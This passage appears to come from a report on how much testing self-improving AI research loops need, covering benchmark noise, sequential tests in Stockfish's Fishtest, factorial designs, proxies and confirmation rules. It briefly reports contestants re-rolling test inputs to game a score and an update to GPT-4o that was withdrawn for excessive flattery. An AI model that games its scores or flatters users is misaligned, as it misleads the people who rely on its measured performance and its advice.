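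METR also mentions AlphaEvolve's work on GPU kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU. Running times vary, but when a kernel takes only milliseconds, a tester can time it thousands of times and average out the noise.

The same is true of better.codes, one of the public contests that Zanolini and Le studied. Contestants improve mathematical bounds, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each proof. One contestant made five consecutive improvements of 0.01 bits each. In a noisy contest, confirming steps that small could take more testing than they were worth, but here all five were certain.

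Contestants can game even a deterministic score if they can change the test inputs. In ECDSA.Fail, a contest to improve a circuit, the test inputs depend on the submitted file, which contains a number that changes the inputs without changing the circuit. Contestants searched for numbers that gave good inputs, and Zanolini and Le report that 19 of 400 accepted submissions were re-rolls of this kind.

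### Where noise did damage

The table gives the same five facts for each loop. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the noise and the price of the test are estimates from other studies of the same benchmark.

| Loop | What it scores | Noise | Cost of one test | Acceptance rule | What survived re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's speedrun agents | Training time to a loss of 3.28 | Loss and time vary between runs and machines | About 90 seconds on eight GPUs | Agent's own choice, with advice to confirm over eight runs | Nothing for two models, 1 to 1.5% for the best two |
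| Prime Intellect's agents (August) | Training steps to a loss of 3.28 | About 0.0013 in loss per run | About ten minutes on eight GPUs, going by the May runs | Mean loss of eight runs below 3.27859 | Up to 564 of 3,290 steps saved under that rule |
| Autoresearch | Prediction error after five minutes of training | 0.011 to 0.112 bits per byte in a similar loop | Five minutes of training | Lower error in one run | About 20 of 700 changes |
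| Darwin Gödel Machine | Share of coding tasks solved | About 4 points on 60 tasks | About $200 for 60 tasks | Agent still runs and can edit code | On Polyglot, 16.5 of 24 points |
| AlphaEvolve | Exact counts, running times | None for counts, small for times | Depends on the problem | Best programs steer later proposals | Exact results need no re-test |

Noise did the most damage where the remaining gains were small compared with the spread in a single test's results. The Darwin Gödel Machine began with a deliberately simple agent that had a lot of room to improve, so crude tests were enough to find a 30-point gain. METR's agents began with code that people had been refining for nearly two years, and the agents' best individual edits saved less than 1 percent. A self-improving system could well pass from the first situation to the second as it uses up the large improvements.

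The other difference was whether the loop confirmed a gain on fresh runs, under conditions the proposer could not change. Prime Intellect's locked test and Karpathy's larger model both provided this check. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 could re-run their own solutions as often as they liked, but still finished with gains that were not real.

In most of these cases a thorough check was affordable. METR's 40 re-runs of one speedrun solution add up to less than an hour of training on a single eight-GPU machine. But METR points out that it may take millions of dollars of computing to measure accurately how a change to pretraining, the main stage of training a large model, affects a frontier model. Repeating that test 40 times would cost 40 times as much.

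## Ways to make testing cheaper

A developer who cannot afford to repeat an expensive test can try to get the same evidence from fewer attempts or make each attempt cheaper. The volunteers who develop Stockfish, a free chess program, have done both for more than a decade. They propose changes, and a public system called Fishtest plays the changed version against the current one on volunteers' computers. Before Fishtest started in 2013, one maintainer ran the tests, and testing held up progress. Within a year Stockfish had gained 120 points of Elo, a measure of chess strength. Between nearly equal opponents, one Elo point adds about 0.14 percentage points to the stronger side's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. By late 2026 volunteers had given more than 20,900 years of processor time and Fishtest had played over 10 billion games.

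### Stopping when the evidence suffices

The sample sizes in earlier sections fix the number of attempts in advance, which wastes attempts when a candidate turns out to be obviously good or bad. But stopping an ordinary test as soon as the result looks significant raises the false positive rate. A tester who applies the 5 percent rule at ten evenly spaced points will find a difference about 19 percent of the time when none exists. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that a self-improving agent always faces this problem because it inspects its own statistics every round.

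The sequential probability ratio test allows a check after every result. Suppose a loop runs the old and new versions of an agent on the same tasks, and the two versions get different results on a quarter of them.

1. The tester states two hypotheses. Under the first, the new version is no better and wins half of the disagreements. Under the second, it is ten points better, which means that it wins 70 percent of them.
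2. The tester chooses the error rates, say a 5 percent chance of accepting a worthless change and a 5 percent chance of rejecting a real ten-point gain.
3. A running total starts at zero. Each time only the new version passes a task, the total rises by ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.34. Each time only the old version passes, it falls by 0.51, since ln(0.3/0.5) is −0.51. Tasks on which the versions agree leave it unchanged.
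4. The tester accepts the change if the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), which is 2.94, and rejects it at −2.94. Anywhere in between, the test goes on to another task.

The test would accept a version that had won 17 disagreements and lost 5, and reject one that had won 10 and lost 13. It needs roughly 130 tasks on average whether the new version is ten points better or no better, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 250. A change that makes the agent ten points worse usually fails within about 50 tasks, which matters in a loop where few changes are improvements.

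Sequential testing saves the least when the true gain lies between the two hypotheses. If the true gain is half the size the tester is looking for, a sequential test uses on average only about 20 percent fewer attempts than a fixed-length test, and some run far longer. The inverse-square rule also still applies. In the computer-chess forum thread *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 - elo0) difference*, Ajedrecista found by simulation that halving the distance between the hypotheses roughly quadruples the average number of games.

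If each task lasts a day, running them one after another would take four months. Running about 30 at a time and checking the total after each batch takes a few extra attempts but only about a week. Even that may be too slow. Sengupta built an agent that could edit its own harness only through a similar sequential test, then left the test out of the live coding runs because it took too long. On 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the rest of the system solved four more than a control version with one model and five more with another, in a single run each. These gains could be luck, because two runs of an unchanged agent would typically differ by about three tasks if their results varied as much as Bjarnason and colleagues' data imply for one of their agents.

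### One Elo point at a time

Fishtest uses the sequential test for nearly every change to how Stockfish plays. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a change first has to pass in short games, where each side has 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, and then in games six times as long. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* gives the two hypotheses as gains of 0 and 2 points for the short games, and 0.5 and 2.5 for the long ones.

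These are points of normalized Elo, which adjusts for how noisy the games are. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that this makes the expected length of a test depend only on the chosen bounds. At Stockfish's current level of noise, two normalized points are worth about one ordinary Elo point. From these bounds it is possible to work out how many short games a change needs on average:

| True gain in Elo points | Average number of short games |
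|---|---|
| 0 | 160,000 |
| 0.5 | 260,000 |
| 1 | 160,000 |
| 2 | 59,000 |

Results from real tests are consistent with this. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) documents a change to Stockfish's search that passed after 89,472 short games and 95,880 long ones, with a measured gain of about 1.5 Elo at each length. A change to how the program fetches data from memory, documented in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1301* (2026), needed 480,448 short games for a measured gain of about 0.7 Elo. Both figures probably overstate the gains, since a sequential test tends to stop when luck favors the candidate.

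Stronger programs need tighter bounds because their developers have smaller gains left to find. The Chess Programming Wiki suggests hypotheses of 0 and 10 points for ordinary engines, 0 and 5 for the top 200, and 0 and 3 for the top 30. The number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so moving from a gap of 10 points to Stockfish's gap of 2 multiplies it by 25.

Stockfish has kept improving in spite of this. Its developers measured gains of up to 46 Elo for Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, and up to 44 for Stockfish 19, released in September. But in the long-game ratings of the Computer Chess Index (2026), its gains slowed from about 78 points a year between versions 9 and 14 to about 15 a year between versions 14 and 18. Part of that decline comes from the rating scale, since the best engines draw more of their games and their ratings bunch together.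 Stockfish kept improving even when individual gains fell to about a point, because volunteers kept supplying games. Its developers call a reliable supply of testing resources "key for the progress of the engine."

Chess programs are unusually easy to test. A game takes about a minute of processor time on average, the rules decide the result without a judge, and a program can generate unlimited test games by playing itself. Developers want the program to win games, so the test measures their goal directly. Fishtest also reduces noise by playing each opening twice with the sides swapped and scoring the two games as a pair. In the February 2026 test of short games, this halved the variance.

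The 185,352 games behind the February change took about 5,900 hours of processor time, assuming each side made 60 moves and used all its time. At five cents an hour, that costs about $300. The same number of agent attempts would cost $341,000 at the $1.84 average that Kapoor and colleagues paid. At five cents an hour, all the computing time ever donated to Fishtest is worth about $9 million, while confirming a single one-point improvement at the leaderboard's prices, with a 3 percent hit rate, would cost $6 million.

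### A cheap test first

Fishtest screens candidates with short games before testing the survivors in long ones. Suppose 3 percent of candidates are real improvements, both stages have 5 percent error rates and play the same number of games, and a long game takes six times as much compute as a short one. About 8 percent of candidates pass the short games, so testing takes about a quarter of the compute it would take to test every candidate in long games. Two stages accept 90 percent of real improvements, compared with 95 percent for one stage. However, a single stage would accept more worthless changes than real improvements, while two stages accept about eleven real improvements for every worthless change.

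The calculation assumes that a change has the same effect in both stages. If some changes help mainly in long games, a strict first stage rejects them. Stockfish's developers once used hypotheses of −1.5 and 4.5 points for the first stage. Uri Blass, a forum member quoted by Zenmastur in *Maximum ELO gain per test game played?*, said the reason was that looser bounds gave such changes a better chance of reaching the long games.

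Evaluators of language models use the same scheme. Flash-HELM, which *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes, runs a cheap version of a benchmark on every model and spends the full budget only on the leaders. The Darwin Gödel Machine likewise ran a ten-task check before longer tests. When the real tasks last days, though, a first stage is cheap only if it uses shorter tasks or fewer of them. A sequential test already uses fewer, so any further saving depends on finding short tasks that predict performance on the long ones.

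### Testing many changes at once

A loop that tests changes one at a time compares runs with each change against runs without it. In a factorial design, every run includes a different mix of the changes, and each change is switched on in half the runs. The tester estimates a change's effect by comparing the half that had it with the half that did not. The other changes are balanced across the two halves, so their effects largely cancel.

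If σ² is the variance of a single run, a factorial experiment with *N* runs in total estimates the effect of each change with a variance of 4σ²/*N*. Testing one change on its own, with *N*/2 runs with it and *N*/2 without, gives the same precision. The same *N* runs can therefore test ten or twenty changes, and the number of runs saved grows with the number of changes.

Pruning rounds like those of Prime Intellect's agents would need fewer runs if they varied many components at once. Removing 20 components one at a time, with eight runs for each removal and eight of the full recipe, would take 168 runs. A Plackett–Burman design, a standard plan that can vary up to 23 components in 24 runs, would take a seventh as many and estimate each effect slightly more precisely.

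The method assumes that the effects add up. Claude Fable 5's pairs of changes violated that assumption because they helped only in combination, and a small factorial design could not separate the effect of such a pair from the effects of other changes. The method also assumes that changes rarely break anything. If each of 20 untested edits had a 5 percent chance of crashing the program, a run with ten of them switched on would finish only about 60 percent of the time. The method works best for edits to a harness, because a loop can switch them on and off between attempts. Changes to how a model is trained require a separate training run for each combination.

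A cruder method is bundling, in which the loop puts several changes into one candidate and tests them together. Five real one-point improvements make a five-point improvement, and detecting it takes 1/25 as many attempts as testing one of them alone, or 1/125 as many as testing all five separately. But at a 3 percent hit rate, a bundle of five untested changes has only a 14 percent chance of containing even one real improvement, and harm from the other changes can hide it.

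Stockfish therefore generally forbids contributors to test several ideas together. They may combine two trivial changes, such as new values for a constant, only if each one failed its own test with a positive or nearly positive score.

Fishtest tunes numerical settings with simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, a method closer to a factorial design. It shifts many settings at once, plays two games between a version with those shifts and one with the opposite shifts, and moves every setting slightly toward the winner. Each pair of games gives some information about all the settings, and the contributor then tests the final values as a single change. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) lists one set of values, tuned for very long games, that passed two confirmation tests in May 2026. The tests ran for 78,172 and 44,360 games and measured gains of about 1.4 and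 2.4 Elo. Confirmation is necessary because tuning many values at once also produces random drift, according to Stockfish's guide.

Factorial designs remain nearly as useful for longer tasks because they reduce the number of attempts needed, whatever each attempt costs, and all the attempts can run in parallel. The main extra risk is that one faulty edit can ruin an attempt that has already run for a day.

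### Graded scores

A pass-or-fail result discards information about how close the agent came to passing. METR makes this point about its own time-horizon method and argues that a continuous score can separate two models with fewer observations. If the quality of an agent's work follows a bell curve and passing means clearing a threshold, pass-or-fail scoring needs 1.6 times as many attempts as continuous scoring when the agent passes half the time, 2.9 times as many at a pass rate of 10 percent, and 8.4 times as many at 2 percent. Continuous scoring is therefore most useful on tasks that are nearly too hard for the agent, where most attempts fail and a pass-or-fail score changes little.

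Long tasks suit partial-credit grading because they have more intermediate results to check. But each check costs money, and PaperBench shows that the grader can cost more than the agent. Partial credit can also reward the wrong kind of progress. An agent that learns to finish the easy parts of every task and abandon the rest may gain more credit than one that completes a few more tasks, and a loop that tests only on partial credit would select the first agent.

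### The most informative tasks

Some tasks distinguish stronger versions from weaker ones more clearly than others do. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. Evaluators can then keep only the questions that separate systems best. On fixed questions, Anchor Points, a method described in the Hugging Face article, ranked 87 model-prompt combinations using 1 to 30 examples. On agent benchmarks, the savings are only a factor of 2 to 3.5.

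An improvement loop can sometimes do much better, because each change has a known purpose. Suppose an edit improves how an agent handles timeouts, and timeouts occur in one task out of ten. A one-point gain on the whole benchmark is then a ten-point gain on those tasks. Testing both versions takes about 196 tasks if only the affected ones are used, compared with 19,600 for the whole benchmark.

The loop must rerun the old version on the chosen tasks, because its results on tasks it failed last time will improve partly by luck. It must also test some of the other nine tenths, in case the edit does harm there. The method needs a large stock of tasks to choose from, so it can't be used on only the five longest tasks in METR's suite, since a tenth of five is less than one.

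### Cheap stand-ins

A proxy is a cheaper test used in place of the real one, such as a small training run instead of a large one, or one-hour tasks instead of week-long ones. It can cut costs by any factor, but it is useful only if changes that improve the proxy score also tend to improve the real score. Across candidate changes, gains on the two tests can be weakly correlated even when scores on both rise together from one model generation to the next.

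A cheap proxy can pick better candidates than the direct test when the budget is small. Suppose a loop tries many candidates and keeps the one with the best score. If true gains follow a bell curve, the winner's expected gain is proportional to the correlation between measured score and true gain. Suppose also that true gains have a standard deviation of one point and the direct test uses 500 paired tasks. Noise then limits the direct test's correlation with true gain to about 0.41. A proxy that costs a hundredth as much allows 50,000 tasks for the same money, which removes almost all the noise. It therefore does better if gains on the proxy correlate with true gains at more than about 0.42. With money for 20,000 direct tasks, the proxy would need a correlation above 0.94.

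So a mediocre proxy can beat a direct test that a loop doesn't have the budget to run properly. As budgets grow, the proxy must be much better to be worth using. The correlation of 0.38 between years in the flight-delay experiments suggests that even a proxy that looks close to the target may fall short of 0.42.

Short chess games are a good but imperfect proxy for long ones. The February 2026 change gained about the same in both, but speeding up the program is a less favourable example. According to Stockfish's guide, a speed-up of about 0.25 percent gives an even chance of passing the test in short games, while long games require about 0.7 percent. The stricter bounds for long games explain some of the difference, but the same speed-up still appears to be worth only about half as much there.

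A change can even be bad in short games and good in long ones. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) documents a change that slowed Stockfish down but seemed to make better use of extra thinking time. It failed in short games, with a measured loss of about 0.6 Elo over 376,800 games, even though the test required only that it not make Stockfish weaker. It gained about 0.4 Elo in long games and then passed in very long ones. A loop that relied on short games alone would have rejected it.

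There is less evidence that small training runs predict the results of large ones. METR mentions small trial runs as a low-compute proxy for testing changes to pretraining, and gives one clear success. Muon, an optimizer that a contributor invented for the NanoGPT speedrun, has since become widely used, even though frontier training runs are far larger. One success doesn't give a success rate, because developers have little reason to publicise ideas that worked in small runs and failed in large ones. The 20 autoresearch changes that carried over to a larger model come closer to giving a rate, but that model was still small.

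Short agent tasks also miss some improvements altogether. For example, an edit might change how an agent summarises its history once the history is too long to reread. That edit has no effect on tasks that finish before then, so short tasks can't detect it, however many are run.

### Feedback from users

A developer whose agent has many users can test a change by giving it to some of them and comparing their results with those of other users. Users pay for the attempts and bring their own tasks, including the long ones that testers struggle to write. If an agent handled a million tasks a day and the developer gave 1 percent of them to each version, it would collect 39,200 attempts per version in four days, enough to detect a one-point gain.

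Developers cannot easily tell whether an attempt succeeded, so they have to rely on signals such as a user's rating or whether the user kept the agent's work. If the signal were wrong for a fifth of successes and a fifth of failures, the measured difference between versions would shrink to 60 percent of the true one, and the test would need 2.8 times as many attempts. Errors that favour one version are worse, because adding users does not remove them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model excessively flattering. Small trials with users had favoured the update.

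Testing on users also requires a version that is safe to release, so it cannot replace earlier tests. For tasks lasting days, user testing covers more realistic work than any benchmark, but it produces fewer results, and they come later.

### Combining the savings

Sequential tests, factorial designs and graded scores all reduce the number of attempts needed, whatever each attempt measures. If a sequential test halved the number, a factorial design cut it sevenfold and graded scores cut it by another factor of 1.6, the total reduction would be about 22-fold, though in practice the savings would not multiply so neatly. At MLE-bench's price of $73 an attempt, a 22-fold reduction would lower the cost of confirming a one-point improvement, without pairing and at a 3 percent hit rate, from about $240 million to about $11 million. Larger savings would have to come from proxies or users, and the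 loop would then no longer measure exactly what it is meant to improve.

| Method | Typical saving | What it assumes | On tasks lasting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential test | About half the attempts | Results arrive one at a time or in batches | Works in batches, but adds days of waiting |
| Staged screening | About fourfold if the first stage costs a sixth as much | Real gains also appear in the cheap stage | Needs short tasks that predict the long ones |
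| Factorial design | Sevenfold for 20 changes in the example above | Effects add up and few changes break the system | Keeps its saving, since runs go in parallel |
| Graded scores | 1.6-fold at a 50 percent pass rate, 8-fold at 2 percent | Partial credit reflects real success | More to grade, at a higher cost per attempt |
| Informative tasks | 2 to 3.5 times on agent benchmarks, up to 100 times for an edit that affects a known tenth of tasks | A large stock of tasks and a good guess at where the edit matters | Little saving, because long tasks are scarce |
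| Proxies | As large as the difference in price | Gains on the proxy correlate with real gains | Largest possible saving, with the least evidence that it holds |
| User feedback | Most of the computing cost of the test | Users' reactions reflect success, and the version is safe to release | Supplies real long tasks, but results are few and late |

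## Whether a loop needs to be sure of each improvement

The methods in the previous section make it easier to confirm a change. A more radical reply to the argument is that a loop doesn't need to confirm each one. Its total progress is the sum of the true effects of the changes it keeps, so it can keep some worthless or harmful changes and still improve if the good ones outweigh them.

### Picking the best of several candidates

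Suppose a loop produces *k* candidates, tests each one once and keeps the highest scorer. The candidates' true effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of σ, so the measured scores have a variance of τ² + σ². If the true effects and the noise both follow bell curves, the highest score is on average *E*ₖ × √(τ² + σ²) above the mean, where *E*ₖ is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard bell curve. *E*ₖ is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.16 for forty.

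Some of the winner's lead is luck. On average, the real share is τ²/(τ² + σ²), the true variance over the total variance, which statisticians call reliability. Multiplying the lead by this share gives

expected true gain = *E*ₖ × τ × √(τ²/(τ² + σ²))

With perfect measurement, the gain would be *E*ₖ × τ, so noise multiplies it by the square root of the reliability. This square root is also the correlation between measured score and true effect, which determined the value of a proxy in the previous section.

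If candidates' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the typical run-to-run figure that Bjarnason and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified, then the reliability of a single run is 0.31. Its square root, 0.55, is the fraction of the available gain that the loop captures. A loop that tests ten candidates once each and keeps the top scorer gains about 0.85 points on average, more than half of the 1.54 it would gain with perfect measurement. It achieves this although a single run has only about a 10 percent chance of detecting a one-point improvement at the 5 percent level, even if the loop knows the old version's score exactly.

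Running each of the ten candidates four times raises the gain to about 1.23 points. Using the same 40 runs to test forty candidates once each gives about 1.20, and testing twenty candidates twice each gives about 1.28. Choosing more candidates or more repeats makes little difference here, unless candidates take a lot of resources to produce.

The loop gains much more by taking many small steps than a few thoroughly tested ones. With 20,000 attempts on a 500-task benchmark, it could run four rounds of ten candidates, test each candidate on every task, and gain about 3.4 points. It could instead run 40 rounds of ten candidates and test each on only 50 tasks. The noise in each score would grow to 4.7 points and the gain per round would fall to about 0.32 points, but the 40 rounds together would gain about 12.7 points. This calculation ignores task-sampling noise and assumes that every round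 produces fresh candidates as good as the last. Under those assumptions, the number of ideas limits the loop more than the amount of testing does.

Selection also slows the inverse-cube growth in the testing needed per point of progress. If the spread of true effects falls from 1 point to half a point, the best of ten single runs gains 0.24 points instead of 0.85. Each point of progress then takes about 3.5 times as much testing. Each further halving multiplies the testing by at most four, compared with eight when the loop confirms every change.

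The flight-delay experiments in *Identical Runs, Different Results* show how well selection works when measurement is almost perfect, with scoring noise only about a twentieth of the spread between runs. Keeping the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules, raised the median score by 0.0081 AUC over a single attempt (interval 0.0063 to 0.0098). Keeping the best of ten raised it by 0.0136. Two extra attempts therefore helped nearly as much as upgrading to a larger model, which added 0.0091.

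The gains were slightly smaller than the roughly 0.009 and 0.016 that the bell-curve formula predicts, presumably because the best runs bunched together near the top. Most of the benefit came from avoiding bad runs. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile of the result by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076. A team could get a reliably better program this way with three attempts, although it would need at least 39 runs of each agent to learn which agent was better.

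### When most candidates do harm

The calculations so far assume that the average candidate neither helps nor hurts, so half of all candidates are improvements. Most measured hit rates are much lower. The table uses the same spread and noise, but its average candidate is worse than the old version, whose score is known exactly.

| Average true effect of a candidate | Hit rate | How much better the best of ten looks | True effect of the best of ten | Average gain per round if the loop re-tests the winner |
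|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | +2.8 points | +0.85 points | +0.92 points |
| −1 point | 16% | +1.8 points | −0.15 points | +0.26 points |
| −2 points | 2.3% | +0.8 points | −1.15 points | +0.03 points |

The last row's hit rate is close to the 3 percent in the autoresearch experiments. On average, the top-scoring candidate of ten appears 0.8 points better than the old version but is actually about 1.1 points worse. Requiring it to beat the old version's score hardly helps, because about three rounds in four would still accept a change, and the accepted changes would be about one point worse on average. The loop's scores would show steady progress while the system got worse, much as METR's weaker agents pursued gains that were only noise on the speedrun.

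A loop that keeps the best of ten candidate changes without a second test breaks even at a hit rate of about 20 percent. Below that rate, the changes it keeps make the system worse on average.

Re-testing fixes this because the luck that made the winner stand out does not carry over to new runs. The last column gives results for a loop that runs the winner 16 more times and keeps it only if those runs beat the old version on average. This loop gains slightly even with the poorest candidates. The ten screening runs also make the re-test more worthwhile, since they raise from 2.3 percent to about 10 percent the chance that the re-tested candidate is a real improvement.

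But progress becomes very expensive. When half the candidates are improvements, a point of progress takes about 12 runs, or 5,900 attempts on a 500-task benchmark. At the $1.84 per attempt that Kapoor and colleagues paid, that costs about $11,000. At a hit rate of 2.3 percent, it takes about 940 runs, or 470,000 attempts, and costs about $860,000. The changes that survive the re-test also add only about a quarter of a point each.

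If every effect shrinks by half, including the average harm, the loop needs four times as many runs to tell good candidates from bad ones and gains half as much from each success, so it needs eight times as many runs for the same total gain. Accepting uncertain changes lets a loop avoid this cubic growth only if its average candidate does little or no harm.

Real hit rates vary widely, from very roughly a third of the harness edits in Cai and colleagues' audit to about one in 30 of a speedrun contributor's ideas. The hit rate may well be above the break-even point for edits to a crude harness and below it for changes to a heavily tuned training script. A loop could therefore accept changes on weaker evidence at first and need stricter tests as it used up the easy improvements.

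The loop can at least detect when loose acceptance is failing. In the worst case above, ten rounds without re-tests would lower the true score by about ten points. One fresh run each of the current and original versions would usually reveal the drop, because the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of only 2.1 points. The loop could then return to the original. This check takes only two runs and prevents a long decline, but it can't produce progress if the candidates are mostly bad.

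### How much testing is worth paying for

Companies face the same choice when they test changes to websites and advertisements. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, studied a marketer who tries two versions on part of a customer list, then gives the rest the version that did better. They chose the test size that maximises total profit, without requiring statistical significance. Their formula for the expected gain is the two-candidate case of the selection formula above.

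"Test & Roll: Profit-Maximizing A/B Tests" uses 2,101 past website tests to estimate how much two versions of a page typically differ. For a page that expects 100,000 visitors, the most profitable test shows each version to 2,284 of them, while a conventional test designed to detect a 2 percent lift needs 18,468 per version. The smaller test picks the worse page 10 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent for the larger one, but it still produces 476 more clicks. Its mistakes mostly happen when the two pages are nearly equal, so they lose few clicks, and fewer visitors see the worse page during the test.

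The most profitable test size also depends on how many tasks the winner will handle. Suppose two versions of an agent each pass about half their tasks and their true pass rates vary by about one point. If the loop will replace the winner after 10,000 tasks, Feit and Berman's formula recommends testing each version on about 1,250 of them. It recommends about 23,000 for a million tasks and about 248,000 for a hundred million. The usual formula for detecting a one-point gain gives 39,200 regardless of how many tasks the winner will handle. Feit and Berman's formula therefore favours small tests inside a fast loop and very large ones before a release to many users. It counts only the loss from giving some users the worse version. Benchmark attempts also use computing power, and including that would make the best test smaller.

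Tripuraneni, Madeka and colleagues (2021) used past randomised trials to compare rules for deciding which changes to roll out. They concluded that the usual 5 percent significance rule was far from optimal for Amazon's supply chain and that the company should set the threshold from its own data.

*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) finds that the best use of limited testing capacity also depends on how gains are distributed. If most gains come from typical ideas, a company should run a few large tests. If most come from rare, very large successes (a distribution with fat tails), it should run many small tests and discard any idea that doesn't show a large gain.

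Suppose a hundred candidate changes together offer ten points of improvement, and the benchmark has 1.5 points of noise per run. If one candidate is worth ten points and the rest nothing, one run of each, or 100 in total, is enough to find it, because the gain is almost seven times the noise. If ten candidates are worth one point each, the loop needs about 18 runs per candidate to find most of them, or about 1,800 in total.

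Nobody has measured whether the gains from AI research have tails this fat. Muon, an optimizer that began as a speedrun entry and spread to other models, is the kind of success that would produce them. The 20 autoresearch changes averaged about half a percent each and look more like the typical ideas in the other case. The tails may also get thinner as a loop uses up the large successes.

Small tests may be worthwhile even without fat tails. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) calculates the value of spreading a fixed pool of 250 million test units over different numbers of ideas. When ideas are plentiful and take no resources to produce, the best plan is to run several orders of magnitude more tests than companies do now, each with low power. This holds for a wide range of settings, even when gains follow a bell curve. Language models bring AI research closer to that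 situation by making ideas easy to generate, although many still need computing power to implement. A company that tests a web page can also discard a bad version without harm, while a loop that keeps a bad change builds its next candidates on it.

### The gate that AlphaZero dropped

Google DeepMind's game-playing programs show that a loop can work with or without confirming each improvement. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned the board game Go by playing against itself and training a neural network on the games. After each stage of training, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it in generating training games only if it won more than 55 percent.

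A new network that was no better than the current one would pass this gate 2 or 3 percent of the time. One that would win 52 percent of games in the long run would pass only about one time in eight, so the gate rejected most small improvements. AlphaZero, the successor DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), had no gate. It trained one network continuously and always used the latest version to generate games.

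The programs could tolerate mistakes for reasons that don't apply to many improvement loops. Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on recent games, so the average step helps, and later training corrects the bad ones. In AlphaGo Zero, training continued even from a network that failed the gate. By contrast, an agent that rewrites its own tools makes large, separate changes, and many of them are harmful.

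### Requiring evidence for every change

The opposite approach is to limit the chance that the loop ever accepts a change that doesn't help. In Statistical Gödel Machines, Wu and colleagues do this by giving the whole sequence of tests a single error budget, say 5 percent. Each candidate goes through four steps.

1. The loop may screen candidates cheaply. It then fixes the candidate, the old version and the scoring rule, so that nothing can change in response to the results.
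2. It reserves a share of the error budget before it sees any results. One schedule gives the *k*th test a share of 0.05/[*k*(*k* + 1)], which is 2.5 percent for the first test and 0.045 percent for the tenth. The shares never add up to more than 5 percent, however many tests follow.
3. It runs both versions on fresh tasks and keeps a running score, much like a gambler's bankroll. The score starts at 1. With a stake of 20 percent, a task that only the new version passes multiplies it by 1.2, and a task that only the old version passes multiplies it by 0.8.
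4. It accepts the change if the score reaches 1 divided by the reserved share. For the first test that is 40, which would take 21 wins in a row, and for the tenth it is 2,200, which would take 43.

If the new version is no better, the score does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 40 is at most 1 in 40. The loop can therefore check the score after every task, as in the sequential tests that Stockfish uses. Raising the threshold means later tests need more attempts, but the number grows slowly. By the usual sample-size formula, the tenth test needs about 2.2 times as many attempts as the first, and the fortieth needs about three times as many.

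Wu and colleagues compared this rule with looser ones in a small numerical problem. The loop chose among seven settings for a program that estimates integrals, and the program's score was the share of 36 problems it solved accurately. In 2,000 simulated sequences of 40 rounds each, they compared a loop that accepted any candidate that did well on eight screening tasks with one that also required confirmation.

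| Rule | Sequences that accepted a worthless or harmful change | Final score | Test pairs per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the starting setting | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test for each change | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then the shrinking error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The strict rule prevented every mistake and reached a slightly higher score, but it took 8.9 times as much testing. The screening-only loop made harmful changes in three quarters of the sequences and still achieved 94 percent of the strict rule's improvement. It could recover because later proposals moved the setting in both directions and could undo a bad change. When the problems required greater accuracy, screening alone made no mistakes and reached the same final score as the strict rule with about a third of the testing.

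Requiring confirmation also makes a loop miss real improvements. In another simulation, Wu and colleagues compared the shrinking budget with an ordinary 5 percent test for each change, using a mixture of useful, neutral and harmful candidates. When the best available gains were small, the shrinking budget accepted an average of 0.32 real improvements per sequence and missed about 17. The ordinary test accepted 1.30 and made about four times as much progress. The shrinking budget reduced the share of sequences with any false acceptance from 3.9 percent to 0.15 percent, but nearly all the mistakes it prevented were neutral changes, which would not have hurt the score.

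Part of the loss came from the test used, which is weak at detecting small gains. But even the best possible test with the same error share and at most 512 results would have detected such a gain only 15 percent of the time by the tenth test.

The rule can reject gains that look convincing. In earlier experiments on CIFAR-10, an image-classification benchmark, 25 paired training runs showed an average improvement of 2.35 points. But one of the lower confidence bounds was about −80 points, because it was calculated with very weak assumptions about how much results can vary. Wu and colleagues no longer count that improvement as confirmed.

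Confirming an improvement takes little time when each test is quick. Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier and let the loop choose new learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the model. The first candidate gained 11.9 points on 25,000 confirmation images, and the loop accepted it. The second gained 0.4 points on the development images but lost 0.02 on the confirmation images, so the loop kept the old version. Training and development took 4.1 hours, and the two confirmations took about a minute in total. Classifying an image takes a fraction of a second, but an agent's attempt at a long task can take a day.

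Wu and colleagues also prove that if each test can collect only a fixed number of win-or-lose results, such a loop will almost certainly stop accepting changes eventually, even if the supply of real improvements never ends. This happens because acceptances become increasingly rare as the error shares shrink. The proof gives no useful estimate of when the loop will stop. A loop could avoid this by collecting more evidence for later tests, but its testing costs would keep rising.

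A fixed minimum gain also limits the number of changes. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proposes accepting a change only if its measured gain exceeds twice the uncertainty of the measurement plus a set margin. If the uncertainty and the margin are one point each, a change has to show a gain of more than three points. Each accepted change must then truly reduce the failure rate by at least one point, so an agent that fails half its tasks could accept at most 50 changes. The rule lets the loop use the same validation data for any number of changes, provided that the complexity of the systems it can reach was limited from the start. Such limits are easy to state for simple models but usually give uselessly wide uncertainties for large neural networks.

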